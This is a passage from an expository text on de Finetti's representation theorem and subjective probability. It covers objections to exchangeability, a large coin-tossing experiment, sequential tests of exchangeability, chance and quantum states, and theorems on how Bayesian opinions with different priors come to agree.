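De Finetti's claim about agreement covers only people who already regard the trials as exchangeable, which leaves open why they do. Believers in chance have the simple explanation that Anna thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant because she believes the coin has the same chance of heads every time. De Finetti thought she needed no such belief. Both sides accept his theorem but disagree about whether it eliminates θ or presupposes it. No calculation can settle this, because the formula is the same on either reading.

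De Finetti complained that the classical phrase "independent events with fixed but unknown probability" was nebulous. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, replied that "independent" is clear on de Finetti's own terms, since de Finetti elsewhere explained it as "devoid of influence on my opinion". The remaining difficulty is the unknown probability, because if every probability is somebody's opinion, an unknown one would be an opinion that nobody holds.

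### The circularity charge

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite discussed the problem in a 1957 paper, *On Unknown Probabilities*. Henry Kyburg raised it again in 1978, as did Gillies in *The subjective theory*. Anna thinks order is irrelevant for her coin but not for a marksman who is learning to shoot. The natural explanation is that she believes the coin has the same chance of heads on every toss and that no toss affects another. If that is her reason, her exchangeable opinion depends on a belief in θ and cannot replace θ. Gillies concluded that people can safely rely on exchangeability only where they already know that the trials are objectively independent, which makes exchangeability redundant.

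The subjectivist answers that exchangeability is a condition on prices for observable events, so somebody who had never heard of chance could satisfy it. Anna can also defend her judgment of exchangeability without mentioning chance, by pointing out that the bend stays the same, the thrower doesn't tire, and nobody swaps the coin.

De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement that presupposes knowledge of the situation. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts this view with the early work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which required everyone to treat outcomes as exchangeable if they had no evidence about order. Other Bayesians side with the early Carnap. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, quotes a well-known textbook's remark that "in practice, ignorance implies exchangeability".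 De Finetti instead agrees with his critics that Anna must know something about the coin, but they disagree about whether that knowledge includes a chance.

People can judge a sequence exchangeable without believing in a constant unknown chance, as Pólya's urn shows. Anyone who has read the rules of the urn will think the order of the colours irrelevant, yet the proportion of white balls changes with every draw, so they can't be reasoning from a constant chance. A critic could reply that the judgement still depends on giving each ball in the urn an equal chance at each draw. De Finetti would call that another opinion, which people form because they can't tell the balls apart by touch. It is plausible that most people judge coin tosses exchangeable because they believe in a constant chance, but they could have other grounds.

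### The game of red or blue

Gillies also has an example in which an exchangeable opinion badly misleads someone. A player keeps a running score, which starts at 0. Each go is a toss of a fair coin, which raises the score by 1 for heads and lowers it by 1 for tails. The result of the go is "blue" if the new score is 0 or more and "red" if it is negative. Suppose Ben sees only the colours and doesn't know the rule. He has no reason to think the order matters, so he treats the goes as exchangeable and gives equal weight to every θ.

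| Colours so far | Ben's probability of blue next | Probability of blue next, given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 blue | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| 70 blue, then 1 red | 0.973 | 0.500 |
| 70 blue, then 30 red | 0.696 | 0 |
| 70 blue, then 31 red | 0.689 | 0.031 |

Ben does well at first, and after any even number of goes that are all blue, his rule of succession is exactly right. He goes wrong once the colour changes. After 70 blue and 30 red, the score must be an even number below zero, so it is −2 or less and the next go cannot bring it back to 0. Ben still thinks blue is more likely than not.

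More goes don't help Ben. The score tends to stay on one side of zero for very long stretches, so in about 40% of games of 1,000 goes, one colour takes at least nine tenths of the goes. If the game continues for ever, the proportion of blue will, with probability 1, keep wandering between values close to 0 and values close to 1, although Ben is certain that it will settle.

For Gillies, the goes are objectively dependent and Ben's mistake was to ignore that. A subjectivist can say that Ben's judgement was careless, and can measure how careless by scoring his forecasts, without using chance. Somebody who knows the rule will treat the coin tosses as exchangeable but not the colours, as de Finetti would advise. The example counts against the view that ignorance justifies exchangeability. It is also awkward for de Finetti's own position, because Ben is coherent and updates correctly, yet no sequence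 of colours can lead him to suspect that their order matters. He ruled that out before the first go.

### Heads and tails in strict alternation

Schwarz's blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* argues that a rational opinion is not exchangeable, using a pattern that de Finetti also considered, in which results strictly alternate. Suppose the first 20 tosses are heads, tails, heads, tails and so on. Schwarz thinks heads is more likely than tails on toss 21, and most people would agree. But the record contains ten heads and ten tails, so a person who gives equal weight to every θ must put the probability of heads at 0.5, just as they would if the same results came in a jumbled order. They must still put it at 0.5 after 10,000 strictly alternating tosses.

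On de Finetti's account of learning, somebody who would expect the alternation to continue never had an exchangeable opinion, because their conditional prices already included that expectation. Such a person can write their opinion as a mixture. Suppose Anna gives 0.0005 to perpetual alternation starting with heads, the same to alternation starting with tails, and the remaining 0.999 to an exchangeable opinion with equal weight on every θ. The exchangeable part gives any particular record of five heads and five tails a probability of 1/2,772, so her weight on alternation rises to 0.58 after ten alternating tosses and 0.9995 after twenty. If the coin ever lands the same way twice in a row, both alternating patterns are ruled out, and her opinion is exactly exchangeable from then on.

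Schwarz suggests a repair along these lines, in which a rational person first sets aside a finite list of deterministic patterns. The rest of the opinion is still a mixture of independent trials, because removing a few infinite sequences, each with probability zero, does not change it. Schwarz adds that one could also include processes in which each result depends on the one before, and ends by asking whether this is what de Finetti's followers intended.

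The repair answers the objection but changes the claim. A careful person's opinion about a real coin is only mostly exchangeable, and de Finetti's formula describes the part that remains when no pattern has shown up. The person has to think of the patterns in advance, or at least allow for them. Ben could have predicted the colours well if he had given some weight to long runs.

### Certainty about a limiting frequency

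An exchangeable opinion makes Anna certain that the frequency of heads has a limit. In *Exchangeability and the Certainty of Objective Randomness* (1976), the philosopher Stephen Spielman showed that she must also be certain that the sequence is random in von Mises's sense, meaning that no gambler's rule could pick out tosses with a different limit. For each θ, the tosses that such a rule selects are independent with the same probability θ of heads, so their frequency of heads also tends to θ with probability 1. Averaging over θ leaves that probability at 1. The argument works for any list of rules, including the list of every rule that a computer could carry out. A subjectivist who claims to hold only opinions, and to believe in no objective probability, is therefore certain of an elaborate fact about the world.

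De Finetti might avoid this problem by rejecting countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive events equals the sum of their probabilities. The step from long finite series to a limit that exists with probability 1 uses this axiom. *The subjective theory* explains that de Finetti accepted additivity only for finite lists, because he thought that nobody could bet on infinitely many events and disliked the consequence that nobody could give every positive whole number the same probability. Without countable additivity, Anna is committed only to claims about finite series, such as how far the frequencies after 1,000 and after 1,000,000 tosses are likely to differ. Gillies thinks de Finetti was wrong to reject the axiom. He cites an argument by Jon Williamson, who imagines a bet on which whole number a computer has printed on a sheet inside a sealed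 parcel. If only a finite amount of money can change hands, the Dutch book argument for finite additivity extends to the endless list.

Even with the stronger axiom, the certainty concerns frequencies, not a θ that acts at each toss. Poirier writes that the theorem commits a researcher to the existence of the limit in a "personal world, not necessarily in the physical universe". The limit also has a meaning in terms of finite bets, as Hintikka argued against Ian Hacking, who had appealed to de Finetti for the view that nobody can sensibly bet on a general law. Suppose Anna puts a weight of 0.1 on "this coin always lands heads" and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over θ. Her price for a ticket that pays 1 if the first n tosses all land heads is then 0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1), which is 0.182 for ten tosses and 0.109 for a hundred. As n grows, the price falls toward 0.1, her probability for the law.

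Spielman's result is most troublesome for someone who claims to have no view about whether frequencies are stable. Such a person shouldn't have an exactly exchangeable opinion.

### 350,757 coin tosses

Does the order of tosses matter for ordinary coins? In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023), Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested a prediction that Persi Diaconis and two co-workers derived from physics in 2007. When people toss a coin, it wobbles slightly, so the side that started on top faces up for more of the flight. Diaconis's team estimated that the coin should land with that side up about 51% of the time.

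Forty-eight people made 350,757 tosses with 44 kinds of coin. Five were students who did this for their bachelor's theses, 35 took part in "marathons" of up to 12 hours, and the rest answered a call on Twitter. They tossed in sequences of 100. Each person chose the starting side of the first toss at random, caught the coin, recorded the result, and started the next toss from the side on which the coin had landed. They filmed the sessions.

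The coins landed on the same side 178,079 times, a rate of 0.508 with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of Clara's interval) from 0.506 to 0.509. The rate of heads was 0.500. The same-side rate varied between people, from 0.487 to 0.601, and fell with practice, from about 0.515 at the start to nearly 0.5 after roughly 10,000 tosses. When Bartoš and colleagues removed the four people with the highest rates, the overall rate was still 0.506. The tossers knew which hypothesis they were testing, so some could have influenced the results, though nothing in the videos looked suspicious.

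Under this procedure, heads and tails are not quite exchangeable. With a same-side rate of 0.508, heads, heads, tails has a probability of 0.125, while heads, tails, heads has a probability of 0.121. If the tossers had picked the starting side at random before every toss, both sequences would have had a probability of exactly 0.125 and order would not have mattered, even with the same coins and hands. Someone who knows the starting sides and someone who doesn't can therefore have different opinions about a single toss and both forecast well.

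### Partial exchangeability

A person who records the starting side can put the tosses into two kinds, those that start heads up and those that start tails up. Within each kind, order may still seem irrelevant, but swapping a toss of one kind with a toss of the other changes the probability. De Finetti introduced the idea of partial exchangeability for such cases in 1938. If both kinds could go on for ever, there is again a representation. Let r₁ and s₁ be the numbers of heads and tails among the tosses that start heads up, and r₂ and s₂ the numbers for tails up. Then

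P(record) = ∫∫ αʳ¹(1 − α)ˢ¹ βʳ²(1 − β)ˢ² dF(α, β)

where α and β play the part of θ for the two kinds, and F spreads its weight over pairs of values.

F determines how much results of one kind affect predictions about the other. If F gives weight only to pairs with α = β, the formula reduces to ordinary exchangeability. If F treats α and β as independent, results of one kind don't affect predictions about the other. The physics of wobbling suggests that α + β = 1, since a coin should favour its starting side equally whether it starts heads up or tails up. Somebody who accepts this and has seen 5,080 heads in 10,000 tosses that started heads up will expect heads in only about 49.2% of tosses that start tails up, before seeing any of them.

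Huttegger notes that de Finetti regarded partial exchangeability as a form of reasoning by analogy. His examples are tosses of two different coins and medical trials with men and women. Suppose Anna acquires a second bent coin, whose θ she again takes to be either 0.5 or 0.7, and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it has the same θ as the first. The 7 heads in 10 tosses of the first coin then raise her probability of heads on the second from 0.6 to 0.623. Once the second coin has a long record of its own, the first coin's tosses hardly affect this probability.

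Exchangeability extends to sequences in which each result may depend on the one before. An opinion is Markov exchangeable if it gives the same probability to any two sequences that start with the same result and contain the same number of each type of transition, such as heads followed by tails. This suits the procedure Bartoš and colleagues used.

Partial exchangeability is a good answer to the objection that de Finetti's theorem covers only the simplest cases, but it sharpens the question of how people choose the kinds. The 48 people differ, so each could count as a separate kind. Each tosser also changes with practice, so even one person's tosses are not exchangeable. If Anna split the tosses by every recorded difference, she would have one toss in each kind and could learn nothing from them unless she linked the kinds through F. She therefore has to ignore some differences, and believers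 in chance say that the right ones to ignore are those that don't alter the chance. De Finetti left the choice to her knowledge of coins, and in this case the decisive knowledge was about wobbling, which someone can film.

### Can a test reject exchangeability?

No record of tosses can prove an exchangeable opinion false, because it is an opinion. Statisticians instead test whether every exchangeable opinion would have assigned the record a low probability. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that lets a statistician check the evidence after every toss and stop at any time.

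Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the tosses strictly alternate, starting with tails. The statistician divides the probability of the record under the rival by its highest probability under any constant θ, and rejects exchangeability if this ratio reaches 20. If she divided by the probability under the true θ instead, the ratio would behave like the capital of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and has at most a 1 in 20 probability of ever reaching $20. Using the highest probability never makes the ratio larger, so the probability of ever rejecting by mistake is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for each θ, and therefore for every exchangeable opinion, because de Finetti's theorem shows that every such opinion is a mixture of constant values of θ. When the tosses do alternate, the ratio is 16 after four tosses and about 29 after five, so she stops there.

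A statistician rarely knows the pattern beforehand, so Ramdas and colleagues average over all rules in which the probability of heads depends on the previous result. The averaged ratio passes 20 after ten alternating tosses. It is only about 1.4 for seven heads followed by three tails, the record that gave Clara some doubt about her model. For a coin whose same-side rate is 0.508, the statistician would typically need more than 100,000 tosses to pass 20.

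The test misses some departures from exchangeability. If the results go two heads, two tails, two heads and so on, each result is followed by the same side as often as by the other, so this version of the test has no power. The statistician can add rules that use more of the earlier results, but no test could catch every departure. If the first toss has a different chance of heads from all the others, the sequence isn't exchangeable, but a single toss can't reveal the difference.

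In the same work, Ramdas and colleagues point out that no test can reliably tell a constant θ from an opinion that is merely exchangeable. So no record of one coin's tosses will ever favor either side in the main dispute, between believers in chance and subjectivists.

In a simpler test, a gambler would bet on each next toss, but could never win anything if every bet had to be fair for all θ. A bet on heads that is fair for θ = 0.5 is not fair for θ = 0.7, and the only bet that is fair for both is no bet. Later researchers avoid this problem by hiding some information from the gambler. In *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), the gambler bets on tosses in pairs. Suppose the gambler is told that tosses 1 and 2 were a head and a tail, but not in which order. Someone with an exchangeable opinion thinks both orders are equally probable, so an even bet on "heads first" is fair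 for every θ. If the tosses alternate starting with heads, a gambler who begins with $1 and stakes everything on "heads first" in each pair has $32 after ten tosses.

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) uses the rank of each new measurement among those so far. If the measurements are exchangeable and there are no ties, the eleventh has a 1/11 probability of being the highest yet, whatever the earlier ranks were. If a programme starts after the tenth measurement, the probability that the next three all set new records is therefore 1/11 × 1/12 × 1/13, or 1 in 1,716. *Betting on Moments* (2026) has a gambler bet on p-values that show how unusual each new observation is compared with the earlier ones.

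If Anna's opinion is strictly exchangeable and a test rejects exchangeability, then by Bayes' theorem she should keep updating as before, because she has only seen something she thought improbable. If the result would change her mind, she must already have given some probability to other hypotheses, as with the alternating coin. Many working statisticians instead adopt an exchangeable model, test it, and replace it if it fails. This is sensible, but it is not conditionalization, and de Finetti's account of learning doesn't describe it.

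### The case for chance

Ramsey, who shared de Finetti's theory of degrees of belief, thought that physics also needed a second, objective kind of probability. In 1980 the American philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule, the Principal Principle, that connects chances with degrees of belief. If somebody is certain that the chance of an event is x, and has no information that bypasses the chance, such as a reliable report of the outcome, then their degree of belief in the event should be x. In symbols, with E for any information that doesn't bypass the chance:

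P(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

Suppose Anna thinks the tosses are independent and have a constant chance of heads, θ, but is unsure what θ is. By Lewis's rule, her probability for heads, heads, tails must be the average of θ²(1 − θ) over the possible values of θ, weighted by how probable she thinks each value is. This is de Finetti's formula, and it makes her opinion exchangeable. Lewis can therefore explain why she thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant, whereas de Finetti starts from that judgment.

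A coin is a poor example of chance. Physicists treat a toss as deterministic, and it looks random because of small variations in how the coin leaves the hand. For a person who can't see the starting side, 0.5 is a sensible probability of heads. If heads starts up, 0.508 is better, or about 0.6 if the tosser is the person with the highest same-side rate. With full information about position, force and spin, the probability would be 0 or 1. Lewis accepted that a deterministic world has no chances other than 0 and 1. Anyone who believes in chance and wants to assign one to the coin must tie it to a specific type of throw.

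Defenders of objective probability can point to radioactive decay. Gillies's example is the probability that an atom of a given uranium isotope will disintegrate within a year, which looks as objective as the isotope's mass. Laboratories that measure it keep finding the same frequency in new samples. A physicist with an exchangeable opinion would expect this, but that expectation doesn't explain why the frequencies agree. A constant chance of disintegration seems to explain it.

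A subjectivist will question how much the chance explains, since it is consistent with any frequency in a finite sample and only makes the observed one very probable. Lewis's principle is needed to connect the chance to what people should expect, and he presented it as something we already believe about chance, without deriving it from anything simpler. For coins, the subjectivist can better explain stable frequencies by the mechanics of the toss. The demand for an explanation is strongest for atoms, because physics offers no known mechanism beneath their probabilities.

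### Unknown quantum states

Some physicists have carried de Finetti's argument into quantum theory. A quantum state is the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probability of every possible result of measuring a system such as an atom. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001), in *Unknown Quantum States*, hold that it represents somebody's knowledge and not a condition of the atom. But physicists often speak of "unknown quantum states". In a procedure called tomography, for example, a device produces many systems, supposedly all in the same unknown state, and an experimenter measures them to find out which state it is. If a state represents somebody's knowledge, then someone other than the experimenter must already know the unknown state, and it is implausible that such a person exists.

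Caves and colleagues remove the phrase in de Finetti's way. The experimenter judges that swapping the systems makes no difference to any prediction, however many systems the device produces. The quantum version of the theorem, which Hudson and Moody first proved in 1976, then implies that the experimenter's overall state for N systems has the form

ρ⁽ᴺ⁾ = ∫ P(ρ) ρ⊗ρ⊗…⊗ρ dρ

Here ρ is a possible state of one system, the product contains N copies of it, and P(ρ) corresponds to F. The experimenter can reason as if a man in the box kept preparing one unknown state, without believing that the man exists. The theorem depends on quantum theory's use of complex numbers. In a version with only real numbers, some exchangeable states cannot be written in this form.

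The experimenter needs more than one kind of measurement to identify the state. Suppose the candidates are electrons with spin "up" along a left-right axis and electrons with spin "up" along a front-back axis. Measuring spin along the vertical axis gives up or down with probability 0.5 for both, so repeating that measurement would never favour either candidate. DeBrota and Love (2021), in *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents*, simulated a learner who starts with exchangeable beliefs and picks one of three spin measurements at random for each system. Those three measurements are enough to identify the state.

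Caves and colleagues argue for subjective probability partly through the example of roulette, where a player who knew the ball's position and speed would give different odds from everyone else. They concede that quantum probabilities don't come from ignorance of hidden details, but argue that they are subjective too. Their theorem shows that tomography doesn't require an unknown state, just as de Finetti's shows that coin tossing doesn't require an unknown θ, and it is open to the same challenge. If asked why the systems are interchangeable, an experimenter will probably answer that the device prepares each of them in the same way. Caves and colleagues can interpret that answer as a description of lasers and crystals, but their opponents will interpret it as a belief that the device produces the same state every time.

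## When different priors lead to the same posterior

Suppose several people agree that the order of the tosses is irrelevant. De Finetti and Cornfield expected a long record of tosses to bring their opinions into agreement. Several theorems support this, but each assumes that the people already share more than their judgement about order.

Three people watch the bent coin. Flora holds the flat prior Beta(1, 1). Martin has handled many bent coins and found them all nearly fair, so he holds Beta(50, 50). Tess thinks that the bend favours tails and holds Beta(2, 8). If the coin keeps landing heads 70% of the time, their probabilities of heads on the next toss change as follows:

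| | Before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 70 in 100 | After 700 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora, Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| Martin, Beta(50, 50) | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.600 | 0.682 |
| Tess, Beta(2, 8) | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.655 | 0.695 |

After ten tosses, the widest gap is 0.217, between Flora and Tess. After 1,000 it is 0.018, between Flora and Martin.

Someone who starts from Beta(a, b) and sees r heads in n tosses predicts heads with probability (a + r)/(a + b + n). Write f for the observed frequency r/n and N for a + b. The distance between prediction and frequency is then

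(a + fn)/(N + n) − f = (a − fN)/(N + n)

The numerator does not contain n. It compares the person's imaginary heads with the number that would match the observed frequency. With f = 0.7, it is −0.4 for Flora, −20 for Martin and −5 for Tess. So Martin's prediction after 1,000 tosses is 0.7 − 20/1,100, or 0.682. Subtracting one person's distance from another's gives the gap between them, and once n is much larger than either person's N, this is roughly

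[(a₁ − fN₁) − (a₂ − fN₂)] / n

For Flora and Martin the gap is about 19.6/n, so ten times as many tosses cut it to about a tenth. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses it is 0.002.

The gap need not shrink with every toss. After 14 heads in 20, Martin and Tess give heads the same probability, 0.533. After 56 heads in 80, their probabilities differ by 0.056, and the gap begins to close for good only after that. Their agreement at 20 tosses was a coincidence. Tess held her opinion much less firmly, so the later tosses moved her further.

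These three people agree that the order of the observations does not matter, see the same record, and give some prior probability to every range of θ. They also hold Beta priors, which the other results do not require.

### A prior that is nearly flat where the data point

In a 1959 lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), Savage asked his audience to imagine weighing a potato. A person holding it has only a vague opinion about its weight, but would accept nearly even odds between 146 and 147 grams if they learned it weighed one or the other. Savage supposed that their prior density varies by at most a few per cent over any ten grams between 100 and 300, and that it is nowhere more than 1,000 times its smallest value in that range.

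The person now puts the potato on a good balance, whose errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and reads 174.3 grams. More than five grams from the reading, the error curve is almost zero, so the posterior has hardly any weight there. Within five grams, the prior is nearly constant, and a constant cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The posterior is therefore very close to a normal curve centred on 174.3 with a standard deviation of 1 gram. Anyone else whose prior meets the same conditions reaches almost the same posterior, however much their prior differs elsewhere. Savage called this precise measurement, and it is now usually called stable estimation.

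The same reasoning gives bounds for the coin. Choose an interval around the observed frequency, and let α be Flora's posterior weight outside the interval divided by her weight inside it. Suppose another person's prior density lies between φ and (1 + β)φ inside the interval and never exceeds Kφ anywhere. Then:

- that person's posterior weight outside the interval is at most Kα;
- their posterior weight on any range of θ inside the interval is between 1/(1 + β + Kα) and (1 + β)(1 + α) times Flora's.

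For the potato, α is less than one in a million, so even if the prior were 1,000 times higher outside the region the data favor, less than 0.1% of the posterior probability would fall there.

Suppose Ugo starts from Beta(2, 2), which has a gentle peak at 0.5. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Flora's posterior probability that θ lies outside the interval from 0.65 to 0.75 is about 0.06%. Ugo's prior density falls from 1.365 to 1.125 across this interval and never exceeds 1.5 anywhere, so β is 0.21 and K is 1.33. His posterior probability for any range inside the interval is therefore between 0.82 and 1.21 times hers. Their actual agreement is much closer, with probabilities for any range of θ differing by at most about 0.011.

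Martin and Tess do not meet the conditions, and their posteriors differ from Flora's. Between 0.65 and 0.75, Tess's prior density falls by a factor of nine and Martin's by a factor of about 13,000. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Martin's probability that θ is below 0.691 is 0.74, while Flora's is 0.27.

Stable estimation suits people who had no strong opinion about the neighbourhood in which the data fall. Savage stressed that whether someone had such an opinion is an empirical fact about that person. Somebody who weighed what may be the same potato yesterday has a sharply peaked prior, and the approximation can fail. The people must also agree about how the balance's errors are distributed. Savage allowed that such agreement gives the probability of the data, for a given weight, a quality that "might cautiously be called 'objectivity'". But he added that these probabilities are opinions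 too, and that experienced statisticians rarely take them literally.

### A normal curve around the observed frequency

With enough tosses, any smooth prior becomes nearly flat over the range of plausible values, because that range keeps narrowing. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise.

After r heads and s tails, a person multiplies their prior by θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ. The logarithm of this multiplier is r log θ + s log(1 − θ), which peaks at the observed frequency f. Its second derivative there is −n/[f(1 − f)]. Near the peak, the multiplier is therefore approximately proportional to

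exp(−n(θ − f)² / [2f(1 − f)])

which is a normal curve centred on f with standard deviation √(f(1 − f)/n). For 700 heads in 1,000, this is √(0.21/1,000), or about 0.0145. The terms left out of the approximation shrink to nothing as n grows. Over a range a few standard deviations wide, a continuous prior is almost constant, so if it is positive at f it cancels out, as it did for the potato. The posterior of anybody with such a prior approaches the same normal curve, in the strong sense that the probabilities of all ranges of θ converge together.

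Martin shows how slowly this can happen. After 1,000 tosses, his posterior mean is 0.682, which is 1.25 standard deviations below 0.7. After a million tosses at the same frequency, it would be 0.00002 below 0.7, which is only 4% of the standard deviation of 0.00046. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√n, so the curves eventually lie on top of each other.

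The theorem is also relevant to Clara. For 700 heads in 1,000, 95% of the normal curve lies between 0.672 and 0.728, and the usual textbook approximation gives her the same two numbers as a 95% confidence interval. Flora is happy to say there is a 95% probability that θ lies between them, but Clara refuses to.

For models with several parameters, Dudley and Haughton describe the classical version of the approximation, in which the normal curve is centred on the parameter values that make the data most probable. They also consider regions at some distance from the true value, such as "θ is below 0.5" for a coin with θ = 0.7. The posterior probability of such a region falls exponentially with the number of observations.

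Statisticians usually state the theorem for a coin with a fixed, true θ. De Finetti would not accept such a θ, but he does not need it, because the derivation uses only the counts. The result therefore holds for any series whose frequency of heads approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, provided that everyone has a prior that is continuous and positive around that limit and thinks that only the counts matter.

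### A finite list of hypotheses

Anna and Ben put all their weight on θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, so their priors are not smooth and the normal curve does not apply to them. Savage covered their case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considered a person with a finite list of hypotheses, under each of which the observations are independent and identically distributed.

Write the opinion as odds on θ = 0.7 against θ = 0.5. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each tail by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. In logarithms, each toss adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and if θ is 0.7 the average change per toss is

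0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6 = 0.082

If θ is 0.5 instead, the odds move the other way, by 0.087 per toss on average. Savage showed that the average change favours the true hypothesis if the two hypotheses give the outcomes different probabilities. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the total change exceeds any given size then approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows.

Anna starts at odds of 1 to 1 on θ = 0.7. Ben gives θ = 0.7 a weight of only 0.2, so he starts at 1 to 4. Each toss multiplies both odds by the same number, so Ben's odds are always a quarter of Anna's. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, Anna's odds are about 3,700 to 1 and Ben's about 940 to 1, but their weights on θ = 0.7 are 0.9997 and 0.9989, and their predictions for the next toss are practically equal. At the average rate of change, Ben's odds reach any given value about 17 tosses after Anna's.

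Savage noted two exceptions to the convergence of posterior opinions. A hypothesis with a prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Coin tosses also can't distinguish between two hypotheses that imply the same θ, such as two theories about which metal is in the coin. For their opinions to converge, people therefore have to consider the same hypotheses, give each a nonzero prior weight, and agree on what each implies about the observations.

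### Merging of whole opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up as agreement among rational agents who are "not too opinionated" and share enough data. The theorem does not require a list of hypotheses, a parameter θ or a judgement that order is irrelevant.

Let P and Q be two people's opinions about an endless series of observations. Suppose that every event to which P gives probability zero also has probability zero for Q (Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). After n observations, the two people may still give different probabilities to events about the rest of the series. Blackwell and Dubins proved that the largest of these differences shrinks to zero as n grows, with Q-probability one. If P also gives probability zero to every event that Q does, then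 both people are certain that their opinions will merge.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by tracking a ratio, which here is Tess's probability for the record so far divided by Flora's. Each new toss multiplies this ratio by Tess's probability for the result over Flora's. In Flora's opinion, the ratio behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game, and a theorem of Joseph Doob implies that such capital converges to a limit. If Tess gives probability zero to every event to which Flora gives probability zero, Tess is certain that the limit is positive. But a product can converge to a positive number only if its later factors approach 1, so the two people's predictions for the next toss must come to agree. The full proof extends this from the next toss to all later events at once.

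If the frequency of heads settles at 0.7, the probability Tess gave the record divided by the probability Flora gave it settles at the ratio of their prior densities at 0.7, which is 0.011, or about 1/90. Further tosses won't make up this difference, even though the two now make nearly the same predictions.

The condition can hold in only one direction. Suppose Otto agrees with Flora, except that he gives a probability of 0.001 to the tosses alternating for ever, which Flora gives a probability of zero. She then rules out everything he rules out, but he does not rule out everything she does. Flora is therefore certain that their predictions will merge, while Otto gives this a probability of 0.999.

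### The condition on mixing distributions

Savage pointed out to Blackwell and Dubins that, for exchangeable opinions, the condition on P and Q is equivalent to the same condition on their priors, which are de Finetti's mixing distributions. The long-run frequency of heads determines θ, so any set of values of θ corresponds to an event about the tosses. Q therefore gives probability 1 to merging if its mixing distribution gives zero weight to every set of values of θ to which P's gives zero weight.

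Flora, Martin and Tess each have a prior density that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so their priors give zero weight to the same sets, and the opinions of any two of them are certain to merge. Anna's and Ben's opinions are also certain to merge, because their priors share the same two values.

The condition is stricter than giving some weight to every range of frequencies, because it also applies to single values. Suppose Vera gives a weight of 0.1 to the coin's long-run frequency of heads being exactly one half and spreads the rest evenly, while Flora gives that value no weight. Flora is certain that their opinions will merge, but Vera gives this a probability of 0.9. If the frequency is exactly one half, they will come to agree about the next toss but never about whether the frequency is exactly one half.

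A weaker condition would hardly be enough for merging of this kind. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) considers sequences of zeros and ones in which P gives every finite record positive probability. If P's predictions merge with Q's, with Q-probability one, then Q must give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P.

### How fast opinions about the whole future merge

The theorem gives no rate. QuantEcon shows that, for opinions like Flora's and Martin's, the largest disagreement about the whole future equals the largest disagreement about ranges or other sets of values of θ. That is much wider than the gap for the next toss. After 700 heads in 1,000, the largest differences between Flora's and Martin's probabilities are roughly these:

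| Events that concern | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| The next toss | 0.018 |
| The next 10 tosses | 0.05 |
| The next 1,000 tosses | 0.34 |
| The whole future | 0.47 |

De Finetti might dismiss the last row, because nobody could settle a bet on an endless series. The row above it concerns bets that people could settle in an afternoon or two. The gap between Flora's and Martin's opinions shrinks like 1/n for the next toss and like 1/√n for the whole future. If heads continue at 70%, they need about 1,860 tosses to come within 0.01 of each other about the next toss, and nearly three million to come that close about all future tosses.

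QuantEcon also simulated a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior, who watched 80 coins with values of θ drawn from the sceptic's prior. Their largest disagreement about the whole future averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Their opinions converged most slowly for coins with θ below 0.004, where the optimist's prior density is very small. The theorem holds for both people, but after 2,000 tosses they still disagreed by more than 0.30 on about a third of the coins.

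An observation can temporarily increase disagreement. In a QuantEcon example with five possible states, the first observation raises the expected disagreement from 0.200 to 0.233, and the second removes it completely.

### Who is certain of the merging

The certainty in the theorem is the forecasters' own. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on the Bayesian reading, one forecaster believes that the two forecasts will converge. The condition on P and Q is natural on this reading, but the result loses much of its appeal under other readings.

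QuantEcon points out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies nothing about a coin whose θ is fixed at 0.65. The sceptic and the optimist are both certain that their opinions will merge, but this certainty allows for exceptions of probability zero, and both give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. For this coin, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees agreement. Clara will care about the difference because she believes in a fixed θ, but a subjectivist won't unless somebody finds a series on which the exceptions matter.

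Blackwell and Dubins's theorem assumes that all probabilities are countably additive, an axiom de Finetti rejected. *Merging and testing opinions* identifies which opinions that are only finitely additive still have the merging property. A follower of de Finetti who wants to base objectivity on merging must either accept the axiom or check that the opinions in question have this property.

Blackwell and Dubins also warn that opinions do not merge just because time passes. If Anna and Ben never see the coin tossed, Anna's probability for heads on toss 1,001 is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.54, the same as for the first toss. Their opinions about the tosses from the 1,001st onwards are as far apart as their opinions about the whole series. Their opinions merge only if they both update on a shared record of tosses by conditionalization.

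### From pairs to communities

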